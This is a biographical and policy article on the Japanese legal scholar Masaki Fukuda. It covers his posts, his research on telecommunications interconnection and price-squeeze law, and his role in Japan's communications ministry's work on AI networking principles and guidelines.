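# Masaki Fukuda: career and work in communications law and AI policy

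## Posts, education and research grants

Masaki Fukuda (福田雅樹) is a Japanese legal scholar and a professor at Osaka University who works on telecommunications law and the governance of artificial intelligence. He directed research at the policy institute of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for telecommunications and broadcasting, when the institute was beginning to study AI. He now sits on the ministry's AI council. Takeshi Fukuda of IBM, who sits on the same council, is a different person.

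Much of his writing on AI concerns "AI networking" (AIネットワーク化), the spread and improvement of AI networks and their wide use in society. An AI network here means an AI system, the communications network it connects to and the other systems it works with, treated as one system. His 2022 research profile from Osaka University is titled *ＡＩネットワークのガバナンスの在り方* ("How AI networks should be governed"). The Osaka University ELSI Center's *member list* gives his fields as information and communications law, economic administrative law (the public law of business regulation) and legislation.

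### Posts

Fukuda's entry in KAKEN, Japan's national database of state research grants, *Fukuda Masaki*, gives the longest run of dates for his posts. KAKEN lists a researcher's affiliation only for years when the researcher held a grant, so the dates show that Fukuda was in a post in a given fiscal year (April to March), but not when he started or left.

Fukuda's ministry post appears on the title page of his slide deck *インテリジェント化が加速するＩＣＴの未来像について* ("On the future of ICT as it becomes more intelligent") (Fukuda, 2015). Two more posts appear in the text and slides of his December 2018 talk, *AIネットワーク化が浸透する社会における法と経済* ("Law and economy in a society permeated by AI networking"). The best source for his present duties is the Osaka University ELSI Center's *年次報告書 2024* (2026), the centre's annual report for the year to March 2025.

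| Date on record | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2011 and 2012 | Associate professor, Faculty of Science and Engineering, Waseda University | KAKEN |
| Fiscal 2013 | Invited researcher, same faculty | KAKEN |
| 20 November 2015 | Research director (調査研究部長), Institute for Information and Communications Policy | Fukuda, 2015 slides |
| Fiscal 2018 and 2019 | Professor, Graduate School of Law, Osaka University | KAKEN |
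| 15 December 2018 | Senior visiting researcher, RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project | Fukuda, 2018 talk |
| 15 December 2018 | Director of the Osaka law school's centre for links with legal and political practice | Fukuda, 2018 talk |
| Fiscal 2020 to 2023, and 2025 | Professor, Research Center on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues, Osaka University | KAKEN |
| March 2025 | Head of that centre's General Research Division | ELSI Center |

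KAKEN, the Osaka pages and his own talks do not show where he studied, what degree he holds, when he entered government service or when Osaka appointed him.

At Waseda, a private university in Tokyo, he was a lawyer in a science and engineering faculty, and his grant there concerned competition law. He already had some contact with the ministry's institute. KAKEN lists a paper on price squeezes that he gave at the institute on 6 July 2012, to a study group on information and communications law. That was more than three years before the slides that name him as the institute's research director.

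The communications ministry's power over the sector is clearest in its control of the airwaves. One of its officials explains, in a career account published by the ministry, that it decides who may use radio spectrum and for what. The official worked on the selection of operators for WiMAX, a wireless data service, in 2007. Many firms applied, and officials had to examine their business plans and publish the steps of the selection process. This kind of economic regulation, in which firms compete for access to something scarce, is close to the subject of Fukuda's legal research.

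The Institute for Information and Communications Policy (IICP) is the ministry's research institute and ran the ministry's first AI study groups. It also trains staff, as shown by a July 2026 ministry personnel notice that includes a chief instructor in the institute's general affairs and training department. Fukuda's Japanese title literally means "head of the research department", so he was in charge of research, not the whole institute. In the November 2015 slides, Fukuda presented the work of a study group that had met earlier that year under Jun Murai of Keio University. Fukuda is not on the group's list of members, so the conclusions are the group's, and he was reporting them as an official.

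By the end of 2018 Fukuda was a university professor again. On 15 December he chaired a roundtable at an international conference and gave its opening talk, in which he described his law professorship at Osaka as his main post and his position at RIKEN, Japan's large state-funded research institute, as a visiting one. His RIKEN team, which worked on AI ethics and society, organised the conference, and the law-school centre he directed was one of the sponsors.

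### The Osaka centre

The Research Center on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues, usually called the ELSI Center, opened in April 2020, and KAKEN lists Fukuda there from that fiscal year. According to Osaka University's *ELSI Co-creation research utilizing knowledge from the humanities and social sciences* (2024), the reasoning behind the center is that before people can use a new technology, it needs both engineering and what the university calls "socio-cultural technology", meaning the tools, know-how and procedures for dealing with the issues the new technology raises.

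Osaka University planned to use face recognition to control entry to its buildings, and its ELSI Center assessed the system's risks between January and March 2024. The trial began that June at 27 places on campus, and the centre published its assessment the same month. The centre also counts ten joint or commissioned research projects with nine outside organisations since April 2020, including the online marketplace Mercari, the electronics firm NEC and the research laboratories of the broadcaster NHK.

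The centre has three divisions. The Practice Research Division builds joint projects with researchers and companies, and the Collaborative Research Division conveys citizens' views to industry and government. Fukuda's General Research Division does more theoretical work on where such issues arise, how governance should work and what methods research on them should use. In March 2025 it had six staff of its own, 20 members with main posts elsewhere in the university and nine visiting members. The staff are mostly lawyers, with specialists in robot law, criminal law, private international law and constitutional law. The English staff list gives Fukuda and the heads of the other two divisions the title "Director/ Professor", but the director of the whole centre is Atsuo Kishimoto, a researcher on risk.

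Fukuda remained connected to the law school after the move, and has taught courses on legislation there to undergraduates and graduate students since fiscal 2020. This probably explains why the Japanese Consulate-General in Strasbourg described him as a professor of the law faculty in its account of an October 2021 symposium with the European Court of Human Rights, although KAKEN lists him at the ELSI Center in that year. At the symposium, he gave the introductory presentation for the session on human rights and AI.

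His work at Osaka also extends beyond communications. Since fiscal 2022 he has held a joint appointment in a university research division on disaster prevention, where his division helps to study how cities should digitise their emergency planning. From fiscal 2022 to 2024 he took part in a project to combine solar power generation with farming on the same land, led by the Osaka scientist Yutaka Ie and funded by the Japan Science and Technology Agency. In fiscal 2024 he also co-wrote two papers in the centre's own series. One sets out the issues raised by virtual spaces and virtual tourism built from three-dimensional scans of real places, and the other examines how Japanese law relates science and technology policy to academic policy. He was one of several contributors to all this work, and the annual report does not specify his share.

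### Research grants

KAKEN lists three grants for Fukuda, the first two of which he led. The original titles below come from the Japanese version of his KAKEN entry, *福田 雅樹*.

| Fiscal years | Subject and original title | Lead researcher and university | Scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | How general competition law controls price squeezes (価格圧搾に対する一般競争法の規定による規律に関する研究) | Masaki Fukuda, Waseda | Scientific Research (C) |
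| 2018–2022 | What substantive rules follow from the general legal scheme for interconnecting telecommunications equipment (電気通信設備の接続に関する一般的制度から導出される実体規範に関する研究) | Masaki Fukuda, Osaka | Scientific Research (C) |
| 2023–2025 | Using AI to judge the risk of child abuse over time, from before birth, and building a system around that judgement (AI活用による産前からの縦断的児童虐待リスク判定と体制構築に向けた基礎研究) | Reiko Okamoto, Osaka | Challenging Research (Exploratory) |

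The two grants he led both fall under social law, the Japanese category that includes competition law, and concern the terms on which telecommunications firms must deal with their rivals. Neither lists AI as a keyword. AI appears only in the third grant, which is in nursing and public health and is led by someone else. No grant covers fiscal 2014 to 2017, which includes his time at the ministry's institute and the start of its AI studies, so the grants database is a poor guide to how he came to work on AI.

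### The child-abuse risk project

Reiko Okamoto's project is about whether AI can help judge the risk that a child will suffer abuse, starting before birth. KAKEN lists its keywords as public health nurses, deep learning, AI, primary screening, municipal maternal and child health, and child abuse risk. Japanese municipalities run the health services for expectant mothers and infants, and their nurses meet families before anyone has reported a concern. The keywords and title indicate that a deep-learning model, which learns patterns from many past cases, would screen the service's information and pick out families for a closer look. "Longitudinal", in the project's English title, means that the assessment would follow the same family over time instead of judging it once. "System development", also in the title, concerns the organisation around the assessment, since a service needs a settled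 way of acting on a risk score.

According to the ELSI Center, Fukuda has taken part in the project's ethical, legal and social research since fiscal 2023. A project of this kind would want a lawyer because a false alarm puts innocent parents under suspicion and a missed case can leave a child without help. His 2022 Osaka University profile predates the project and is about AI networks in general, but two of the risks it describes apply here: profiling can expose private matters, and people can be treated unfairly when someone relies on an output that reproduces society's existing biases.

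Colleagues at the centre have worked on the same problem without Fukuda. The Osaka University ELSI Center lists a September 2025 paper by Kishimoto and Fumiko Kudo on media coverage of AI for assessing child abuse, with cases from Mie Prefecture and the national Children and Families Agency.

KAKEN also lists no results for him from Okamoto's project. It lists three fellow researchers, Okamoto, Miho Tanaka and Norio Sakai, but no joint publications between him and any of them. All 16 articles and presentations under his name come from the two telecommunications grants, and the latest dates from 2020.

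## Research on competition and access in telecommunications

Both grants that Fukuda led concern a problem Japan has faced since it opened its telephone market to competition in 1985. A new operator can build its own switches and long-distance lines, but laying a line to every home would take too much time and money, so it has to use lines belonging to the former state monopoly, Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (NTT), which sells services to the same people. In March 2015 NTT's regional companies, NTT East and NTT West, still had about 99.9% of the copper lines to customers and 78.3% of the fibre lines, according to Maki Sato and Katsutoshi Ishioka's *接続取引に対する独占禁止法の適用* ("Application of the Antimonopoly Law to connection dealings", 2017).

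Two laws govern the terms on which a newcomer can use those lines. The communications ministry administers the Telecommunications Business Act, which sets rules in advance for interconnection, the linking of operators' equipment so that their users can reach each other. The Japan Fair Trade Commission enforces the Antimonopoly Act, Japan's general competition law, against firms in any industry that shut out their rivals. The commission and the ministry issue joint guidelines on how the laws apply. In the 2012 version, *電気通信事業分野における競争の促進に関する指針* ("Guidelines for promoting competition in telecommunications"), they argued that the sector needs its own rules as well as the general law, because some operators control facilities that rivals depend on and cannot replace.

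### The duty to accept interconnection

Article 32 of the Telecommunications Business Act applies to every operator that has lines, not only to NTT. The operator must accept another operator's request to connect to its lines unless one of four grounds for refusal applies:

- the connection could disrupt the smooth provision of telecommunications services;
- it could unduly harm the interests of the operator that receives the request;
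- the applicant has failed to pay its share of the interconnection costs, or may fail to;
- installing or altering the necessary equipment would be extremely difficult, technically or economically.

The first two grounds are in the act and the others in a ministerial ordinance, according to NTT Docomo's interconnection guide, *関連法規及び接続約款* ("Related laws and interconnection terms").

Stricter rules apply to networks that the minister designates as especially important. Under Article 33, the owner of a designated fixed network must get the minister's approval for its standard terms, publish them and connect rivals only on those terms. It must also let rivals use separate parts of the network, so that they pay only for the functions they need. Owners of designated mobile networks file their terms with the minister under Article 34, but do not need approval. If negotiations fail, the minister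 can order the parties to resume them and can settle the details. The minister can also issue a "business improvement order" against an operator that handles interconnection unfairly.

### Price squeezes and the NTT East case

A right to connect is of little use if the price is too high for a firm to compete. In a price squeeze, a firm sells its rivals an input they need while competing with them for customers, and charges so much for the input relative to its own retail price that they cannot cover their costs. If the retail price is *r*, the input price is *w* and a rival's other costs per customer are *c*, the rival can match the retail price without a loss only if *r* − *w* is at least *c*.

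The leading Japanese case concerned New Family Type, a fibre service for detached houses that NTT East launched in June 2002. NTT East could give each house its own fibre or split one fibre among as many as 32 houses. Ishioka (2011), in *接続と競争政策* ("Interconnection and competition policy"), gives the monthly charges a rival would have paid. A dedicated fibre cost at least 6,328 yen. A shared fibre cost 20,130 yen if it served one customer, but 2,326 yen per customer if it served 32.

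NTT East told the ministry that it would use shared fibre. It assumed about 19 customers per fibre, put the charge at about 4,906 yen for each of them and set a retail price of 5,800 yen. This mattered because the ministry did not allow the retail price to fall below the interconnection charge. In practice NTT East gave almost every customer a dedicated fibre. When the ministry asked for details in September 2003, only six of 118,627 lines used the shared system. A rival offering the same kind of connection therefore faced these prices:

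| Period | NTT East's retail price (yen) | Minimum charge to a rival for dedicated fibre (yen) | Left for the rival's other costs (yen) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2002 to March 2003 | 5,800 | 6,328 | −528 |
| April 2003 to March 2004 | 4,500 | 6,328 | −1,828 |

On 17 December 2010 the Supreme Court held that NTT East had broken the Antimonopoly Act's ban on private monopolisation, which covers shutting out competitors. NTT East was in effect the only supplier of fibre for interconnection, and the court found that it had offered terms no rival could sensibly accept. Under those terms, even a very efficient rival would have lost money on each customer before paying for staff, equipment or advertising.

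The ministry had not ordered NTT East to change its prices, but the court held that this did not affect whether the company had broken the Antimonopoly Act. In *事業（規制）法に基づく行政上の諸規制と独禁法の適用関係論再考* ("Reconsidering how sector regulation and the Antimonopoly Act apply together"), the Nihon University law professor Tomooka (2018) considers this part of the ruling important because it means that a regulator's inaction does not protect an operator from competition law.

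Ishioka, who teaches at Keio University, thinks the court found the wrong problem. Hardly anyone was trying to sell home fibre over dedicated lines. He found only one example, a small firm in Ebetsu, Hokkaido, which charged 8,800 yen. NTT East had cut its prices to compete with Tokyo Electric Power and another company that owned fibre. The newcomers who needed NTT East's lines mostly wanted to share them, but they could match its price only by filling about 60% of each shared fibre, which NTT East could not do either. In Ishioka's view, the terms for sharing fibre had shut them out before the retail price mattered.

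More broadly, he argues that lowering interconnection charges, the ministry's usual remedy, had done nothing for competition in home fibre. NTT East chose when to propose new terms, and the minister had to approve them if they met the conditions in the act. Ishioka wanted competition law to apply to the terms themselves.

The later figures support only part of this. Sato and Ishioka report that NTT East cut its monthly home fibre price, including internet access, from 6,200 to 5,500 yen in 2012, after the charge for shared lines fell substantially. By March 2014 six operators were selling fibre services over NTT's shared lines. But in March 2015 rivals had only about one million fibre contracts through interconnection, compared with about 3.5 million over their own fibre. Ishioka's 2011 paper came out of joint research with SoftBank, an operator that wanted better access to NTT's lines. In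 it he thanked Sato, then a manager in SoftBank Telecom's legal strategy office.

### Fukuda's work on price squeezes

Fukuda's first grant began in April 2011, less than four months after the Supreme Court's judgment. He compared court decisions and legal theory in Japan, the United States and the European Union, according to his final report, *Study Concerning the Regulations Against Price Squeeze*. He also compared price squeezes with three related practices: refusing to deal with a rival, pricing below cost to drive rivals out, and offering a bundle discount that a rival selling only one of the products cannot match.

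A price squeeze is hard to classify. If the problem is the high input price, the squeeze resembles a refusal to supply, and a court must ask whether rivals need the input. If the problem is the low retail price, it resembles selling below cost. The Fair Trade Commission's 2009 guidelines treated the squeeze as a kind of refusal or discrimination, whereas the Supreme Court saw elements of both refusal and underpricing in NTT East's conduct.

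Wakabayashi of Komazawa University, in *市場支配的事業者に対する競争法による規制* ("Competition-law control of dominant firms"), lists other points of dispute, including whether squeezes are a matter for competition law rather than sector regulators, and whether courts can judge them. A 1998 European Commission notice offered one test, which was whether the dominant firm's own retail business could make a profit if it paid the price that the firm charged its rivals. The test uses the dominant firm's costs, so it does not protect rivals that are unprofitable only because they are inefficient.

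Fukuda spoke about the American rules at Akita International University on 24 June 2012, and that July he spoke at the ministry's institute about how the tests for illegality had developed. The grant also covered public utility law, since the ministry has its own power to stop a squeeze. Under the 2012 guidelines, it can require new interconnection terms if a charge is unreasonably high compared with the retail price minus selling costs. In his summary of the project, Fukuda describes the comparison but does not recommend a test for Japan.

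Tomooka's article shows more clearly how Fukuda thinks the two laws fit together. Tomooka quotes his 2008 reading of the joint guidelines, that they treat the laws as independent and allow both to apply to the same conduct. This agrees with the position the Supreme Court took two years later. Tomooka also cites him on the ministry's power to stop certain conduct by dominant operators without having to show that the conduct has already harmed competition.

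Tomooka starts from the sector law and asks how much "room for competition" it leaves. If a regulation fixes a charge exactly, the operator has made no choice that could violate competition law. The Tokyo District Court reasoned this way in 2005 when it rejected a claim that the uniform charges of NTT East and NTT West amounted to a cartel.

### The article on platforms

With Shuya Hayashi, a competition lawyer at Nagoya University, Fukuda extended this work from lines to platforms, the services through which other firms reach users over a network. Their article, *Competition Law Analysis concerning Platforms in the Telecommunications Sector*, appeared in two parts in the Nagoya University law journal, the first in issue 252 (2013, pages 1 to 70) and the second in issue 253 (2014, pages 225 to 269).

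Fukuda and Hayashi examine how competition law relates to the Telecommunications Business Act when firms merge and when they cooperate while remaining separate. On cooperation, they begin with the dispute over L-mode, an NTT service that brought simple internet pages to fixed telephones, and with the creation of special prohibitions for dominant operators. They then follow the debate as it moved from networks to platforms and to the "layers" of the industry, such as networks, services and devices. The first part ends with the ministry's New Competition Promotion Program 2010, and the second covers more recent debates.

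The prohibitions, which date from 2001, cover ways that control of one layer can give an operator an advantage in another. For example, a dominant operator may not give its sales staff information about a rival's customers that it learned through interconnection. The NTT East case involved a related problem. The company did not tell rivals where it had unused fibre, but its own sales department used that information to choose which homes to visit.

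More than six years before the joint article, Hayashi had proposed, on his own, a way to decide when platforms need special rules. In *経済法から見たＩＣＴプラットフォームの意義と検討課題* ("ICT platforms from the viewpoint of economic law"), a 2007 presentation to a ministry study group, he began with network effects, the rise in a service's value to each user as more users join. If these were weak, or if rivals could overcome them through innovation, he thought the Antimonopoly Act was enough. Otherwise, he proposed looking for signs of market power, such as higher prices, lower quality or slower innovation, and considering extra rules in sector law. A platform could raise this concern without owning an essential physical facility.

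### What the duty requires

Fukuda's second grant, which ran from 2018 to 2022, funded further work on Article 32, on what an operator must do when it receives a request. Sato and Ishioka read the article narrowly, as obliging the operator to respond and negotiate but not to reach an agreement. They point out that the minister's first remedy is an order to start or resume talks, and that the act has no direct penalty for a wrongful refusal. In practice a newcomer first sends NTT an inquiry, and does not apply if NTT answers that the connection is impossible. Sato and Ishioka argue that NTT East and NTT West should have a stronger duty, because Article 33 exists to open their networks to rivals.

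SoftBank tested the limits of the duty by asking the Tokyo District Court for an injunction under the Antimonopoly Act. NTT had changed its shared system to split each fibre into four at the exchange and each of those lines into eight near customers' homes. A rival had to rent a whole eight-way line and paid the same whether it served one home or eight. SoftBank wanted to rent single branches instead. NTT also decided which homes each line could reach, and in September 2014 NTT East and NTT West themselves averaged only 3.3 customers per line.

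The court refused in June 2014. The Telecommunications Business Act barred NTT from connecting rivals on terms the minister had not approved, and the court would not use competition law to impose a contradictory duty. It also held that Article 32 did not let one side write the terms and force the other to accept them without going through the minister's dispute procedure.

Tomooka disagrees with the first point. He thinks the approved terms still left room for competition because they did not deal with single branches, so there was reason to examine NTT's conduct under the Antimonopoly Act. Practical arguments also supported NTT. Ishioka records that a ministry council concluded in 2007 that sharing the equipment could lower service quality and would require new systems to sort the traffic, and that rivals might be able to install their own equipment. KDDI, another operator that had asked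 for single branches, had changed its position by February 2011 and warned against introducing them too readily.

Fukuda made this judgment the central case in a talk on 1 November 2019. His outline, *接続義務に関する序論的考察* ("Introductory thoughts on the interconnection duty"), covers the court's reasoning, then the conduct the duty requires, and then the duty's effects in private law. He gave another talk on the duty's content and private-law effects in 2020.

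The private-law question is whether an operator can enforce the duty in an ordinary civil court or must rely on the minister. In *Study on the Substantive Norms Derived from the General Systems*, his report for fiscal 2022, Fukuda describes drawing on three areas of law to answer it. The law on compulsory contracts bears on whether a court can force an operator to enter an agreement. The law on ending long-term contracts matters when an operator wants to disconnect a rival it already serves. The third area concerns whether breaking an administrative rule affects a contract's validity or gives the other party a claim.

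He also traced the history of the duty and compared it with European and American rules, with access to networks in other public utilities, and with wholesale supply, in which a rival resells the network owner's finished service instead of connecting its own equipment. Wholesale supply had become a major alternative to interconnection in fibre. NTT East and NTT West began offering it in February 2015 and had 2.35 million contracts through it by September, although about 87% of these came from existing NTT customers who had switched. Fukuda took account of rules on wholesale supply that Japan adopted in 2022.

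In his summary of the completed project, Fukuda concludes that interpretations of the duty and of business improvement orders should be sorted by the situation in which a dispute arises, and he reports having organised them this way. He also identified possible changes to the law governing which operators owe the duty and which facilities it covers, but the summary does not specify them, so it is unclear whether he favours a wider or a narrower duty. He had planned to publish an article on his interim findings by March 2020, but it did not appear by then. KAKEN lists no publications or presentations from the grant other than the 2019 and 2020 talks.

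## Work on AI policy for the communications ministry

The communications ministry began studying AI in early 2015 through its policy institute. Fukuda worked on the subject first as an official and later as an outside member of the ministry's AI council. His slides from November 2015 and his answers to an advisory council in April 2016 show his own contribution most clearly.

### The 2015 study group

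Jun Murai's group on the future of intelligent information technology met five times between February and June 2015 and published its report on 30 June. Most of its 11 other members came from business, including the heads of NTT Data, Intel's Japanese subsidiary and the machine-learning firm Preferred Networks. The AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo was also a member.

The group thought that several technologies were improving at once and at a growing pace. It named six elements: computing and network capacity, AI, the conversion of everything into data, the global spread of the internet, distributed processing, and links between the human brain and AI. In its summary of the report, *インテリジェント化が加速するICTの未来像に関する研究会 報告書(2015) 概要版* (2015), the ministry's institute put the growth in computing power at about ten-million-fold in 35 years.

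Fukuda's slides of 20 November 2015 mostly follow this summary, but differ on the "singularity", the point at which AI starts to improve itself at an accelerating rate. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted it for 2045. Most of the group expected AI to beat people at some tasks by then, but not to match them at tasks that depend on having a body and living in society. The summary adds only that AI could surpass people in the longer run. On his slide, Fukuda says the most important point is that AI that might rival people is certain to arrive in the near future, and that laws and policy should assume this. He later described this as the group's recommendation, so it was probably not his own idea, but he gave it a prominence it lacks in the summary.

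He also included forecasts that are not in the summary. One was an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that automating knowledge work would be worth more than $5 trillion in 2025. Another, from a slide based on material Matsuo had given the group, was that AI would support lawyers, doctors and accountants within about five years, and take over judgement, decisions and creative work after about 15. The group expected AI to create jobs as well as replace them, but did not know which would happen first.

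The group left five tasks for the government: setting principles for research and development, addressing legal and ethical questions, dealing with privacy and the concentration of personal data, redesigning education and work, and studying AI's effects on society. Its example principles were that people should keep final control of AI and that systems should withstand attacks and protect privacy. It also warned that countries that were too cautious about ethics would fall behind. In his slides, Fukuda omits that warning and stresses that Japan should involve other countries in the work.

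### The 2016 study group on AI networking

The institute convened a second group in February 2016 to take up these tasks. Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo chaired it, and most of its 36 members were academics in fields including computer science, law, economics and philosophy. Murai was its adviser, and Shuya Hayashi, who had written the article on platforms with Fukuda, was a member. The group published an interim report on 15 April and a final one on 20 June.

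The interim report defined AI networking as building and improving communications network systems that include AI as a component. Even a single AI service running in the cloud counts as an AI network under the definition in Sudo's March 2017 slides, although the group was more interested in AI systems that work together.

The group adapted four stages of development from the 2015 report. The slides Fukuda presented on the interim report also list separate risks for each stage. The examples below come from the 2015 summary.

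| Stage | Example | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An AI system works alone over a network to help people | Searching past court cases | Hacking, accidents, crime, loss of privacy, harm to consumers, systems nobody can understand |
| 2. AI systems form networks and coordinate with each other | Traffic and logistics | Unintended events when many kinds of AI share a network; most of the earlier risks grow |
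| 3. AI networks extend people's physical and mental abilities | Artificial limbs | Loss of dignity and personal autonomy; greater risks to privacy |
| 4. People and AI networks live together | An AI that acts like a butler or a family member | Loss of human control, manipulation of voters, unclear responsibility for government decisions |

The group named its goal the Wisdom Network Society (智連社会, WINS). In this human-centred society, people would live alongside AI networks and could create, share and link data, information and knowledge freely and safely, which would let them cooperate across distance in every field. Fukuda explained the name by contrasting it with a law of 2000 that described a society built on information, and cabinet decisions of 2007 and 2013 that described one built on knowledge. "Wisdom" meant the ability to deal with things, which people develop by applying intelligence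 to data, information and knowledge.

Principles for AI research and development came first among the interim report's 14 tasks. The group took the OECD's privacy and security guidelines as its model and proposed eight principles:

- **Transparency:** people can explain and check how the system behaves.
- **User assistance:** the system helps its users and gives them suitable choices.
- **Controllability:** humans can control the system.
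- **Security:** the system is robust and dependable.
- **Safety:** it does not endanger the lives or bodies of users or others.
- **Privacy:** it does not infringe the privacy of users or others.
- **Ethics:** research and development respect human dignity and personal autonomy.
- **Accountability:** researchers and developers answer to users and others affected.

The last principle mentions only users in the institute's summary of the interim report, but it was widened to "related stakeholders such as users" in the English version for the G7 ministers.

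The report's second task, on competition, resembles telecommunications law. The group wanted the government to look at how AI systems could connect and work together, and how to help firms negotiate those connections and settle their disputes. It also wanted a classification of supplier conduct that could harm competition. Fukuda and Hayashi had both studied the same problems in telecommunications, but nothing shows whether either of them proposed this part.

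The record of the group's 12 April meeting lists Fukuda among the officials present but attributes no remarks to him. It gives the staff's answers under the name of the secretariat. Hayashi asked why the draft report described no role for the ministry or the government. The secretariat replied that the report was for an international audience because all countries would face these problems, and that the ministry would naturally take on the tasks that fell to it in Japan.

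The members also discussed how binding the rules should be. Sudo thought that industry standards and agreements between groups now had more influence than legislation, and that Japan should plan accordingly. Fumio Shimpo of Keio University saw a problem with relying on a lack of regulation, because Japanese organisations often hold back even when no law forbids what they want to do. He also thought that Japan was badly placed to follow international discussions and would do better to raise questions that other countries had not yet considered. He saw the principles as a good opportunity to do this.

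### Questions from the advisory council

Fukuda presented the interim report on 26 April 2016 to the technology subcommittee of the Information and Communications Council, which advises the minister. According to the minutes, he went through the slides in such detail that the chair asked him to be brief. He then covered the risks and the principles, and said the ministry hoped the G7 and the OECD would discuss them. He stressed that the framework would not be binding, and that neither Japan alone nor governments alone could settle the issues.

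Yoichi Suzuki, the deputy chair, thought the report defined security too narrowly. It listed opaque systems and loss of control as separate risks, but he considered much of this to be part of security, which also covers a system's integrity and availability. He added that a network of AI systems would need ways to verify the identity of software agents as well as people. Fukuda answered that the group had separated the two risks because they had long attracted particular attention. He agreed that security meant more than secrecy and pointed out that a later slide covered integrity and availability.

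Akiko Aizawa doubted that anyone could predict AI 30 years ahead, and suggested concentrating on nearer-term problems, such as military use, or on the links between AI systems. Fukuda replied that the four stages were a way of thinking about effects and risks, and that the group had not attached dates to them. He said some fields might already be close to the second stage while others were still at the first. The report did contain forecasts for each decade from the 2020s to the 2040s, but he called these provisional because research was moving fast.

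Other members asked about the report's forecast that AI networking would directly add 121 trillion yen to Japan's annual output by 2045. Reiko Aoki thought the forecast should include growth in regional economies. Fukuda said the group had left this out, along with other indirect effects, because it depended on local conditions and policy as well as on AI. He expected the indirect effects to be very large, but could not say whether they would exceed the direct ones.

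When Keiko Chino asked where the figure came from, Fukuda said that the Mitsubishi Research Institute had interviewed experts and combined their answers. This is weak support for such a precise number. Two weeks earlier, the institute had told the study group that its high and low estimates simply reflected the range of the experts' views. Naoki Ota, an adviser to the minister, had warned that people would ask how the forecast fitted an economy with potential growth below 1%.

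Chino also asked why the group had almost no members from industry. Fukuda explained that long-term problems were hard to foresee, so the ministry had wanted academics to discuss them broadly first. He promised that the group would hear from companies and that later discussions would include industry and the public. Nanako Ishido worried that so much attention to risk could slow the use of AI, and asked for measures to remove obstacles as well. Fukuda replied in general terms that the ministry would look at the issues as a whole so that AI networking could develop smoothly and its benefits spread.

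### From Takamatsu to the OECD

Three days later, the G7's information and communications ministers met in Takamatsu, in western Japan. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's communications minister, proposed that the G7 countries lead an international discussion of guidelines for AI research and development. The guidelines would be non-binding and non-regulatory, and would cover AI systems that can connect to a network. She handed out the eight principles as a starting point. Sudo reported in his March 2017 slides that the other countries supported her proposal, which means they agreed to discuss guidelines. They did not adopt the eight principles.

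Sudo gave two reasons for this approach. An AI system with no network connection can usually do immediate harm only where it is, but harm from a connected one can cross borders at once, so countries need to deal with it together. He also thought binding rules could hold back research and fair competition.

By March 2017 the draft had nine principles. The new one, collaboration, was listed first and mainly concerned the benefits of AI networking. In July the ministry's new AI council attached draft development guidelines "for international discussions" to its first report, *報告書2017* (2017). The ministry was still presenting the Takamatsu proposal abroad the following spring, when one of its officials described it in *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya 2018) at a United Nations forum in Geneva.

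The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019. Like the Japanese draft, they are non-binding and cover transparency, security, safety and accountability. The Japanese government had wanted this kind of result since 2016, but the similarity does not show how much the OECD took from its draft. Sudo's slides list other groups that were working on the same questions by early 2017, including the engineering body IEEE, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee and the Future of Life Institute, which had published its Asilomar AI principles. Fukuda's documented part in this was announcing the plan to the advisory council.

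### The ministry's AI council

The ministry set up the Conference toward AI Network Society (AIネットワーク社会推進会議) in October 2016, again with Sudo as chair. Fukuda is not on an early membership list, probably the original, or on the list that accompanied the July 2017 report. He first appears, as a law professor at Osaka, on an undated list that is probably from mid-2018. He therefore seems to have joined between July 2017 and mid-2018, at least a year after he spoke for the study group as an official.

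The council then had 41 members, and Fukuda was also on both of its subcommittees. One assessed the effects of AI networking. The other had replaced a subcommittee on development principles. Under its terms of reference, it was to work out what people and organisations should consider when they use AI, and to follow the international talks on the development guidelines. Sudo had argued in 2017 that Japan needed two kinds of guidance, one for developers of AI systems and one for the service providers and end users who use them.

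The council published its guidelines on using AI in August 2019. It then turned to how companies were applying such principles. *報告書2021（概要）* (2021), a summary of that year's report, covers the use of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic and hearings with businesses about making AI safe and trustworthy. A collection of good practices followed in July 2022, with presentations from SoftBank, Panasonic, Mercari, KDDI and others on AI ethics, staff training and the risks of relying on other firms' AI.

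In April 2024 the communications ministry and the industry ministry issued the AI Guidelines for Business, which combined and updated the council's 2017 draft for developers, its 2019 guidelines for users and the industry ministry's guidelines on AI governance. They are still soft law, or legally non-binding principles and guidance, as Sudo's group had wanted in 2016. By September 2024 a communications ministry official was introducing them to internet companies as part of the ministry's work on the safe use of AI.

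Fukuda was still a member on 7 August 2026, by which time the council had shrunk to 25 people. The Japan Fair Trade Commission, the regulator at the centre of his earlier research, was not an observer in 2018 but now sends one from its office for digital markets. By November 2025 the council also had a 32-person group on AI governance, with members from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SoftBank. The group included Hayashi but not Fukuda.

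## His account of AI networks, their risks and the law

### The book and articles

Fukuda's largest publication on AI is *AIがつなげる社会* ("The society that AI connects"), a 389-page book on law and policy that he edited with Shuya Hayashi and the information-law scholar Satoshi Narihara. Kobundo published it in November 2017, and a Chinese edition followed in 2020. According to the National Diet Library's catalogue, Fukuda wrote the opening chapter, on how to govern AI networking so that it leads to the Wisdom Network Society. A roundtable on risk scenarios comes next, followed by Narihara's chapter on principles for AI research.

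Later parts of the book cover the flow of data, privacy and security, the basic rules of society, and people's place in an age of AI networks. In his one-page summary of the project, Hayashi mentions lost jobs, the use of AI in elections, and rights and responsibilities relating to robots. He wants governance to protect users and stop harm from spreading to others, and treats fair competition as a precondition. His list of remaining tasks closely follows the ministry study group's 2016 list, so the book partly continues the work of Fukuda's time as an official.

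According to the catalogue's note on the editors, Fukuda completed a doctorate in interdisciplinary information studies at the University of Tokyo. He was already a law professor at Osaka when the book appeared.

Three articles accompany the book. *Prospects and Issues of AI Networking* (2017) is a nine-page article in the *Journal of Information and Communication Research*. A longer 2018 article in the Nagoya University law journal deals with social, economic, ethical and legal issues, and a 2019 article relates the benefits and risks of AI to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

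His work since 2022 has been more collaborative. Besides the two papers he co-wrote at the ELSI Center in fiscal 2024, he joined Okamoto's project on child-abuse risk. The project started slowly, and according to its KAKEN record for fiscal 2023, the team held one full meeting and reviewed existing risk-assessment tools and reports on children's deaths. The team then planned to interview officials, child-welfare staff and public health specialists about what data an AI model should use, and finally to make recommendations to government.

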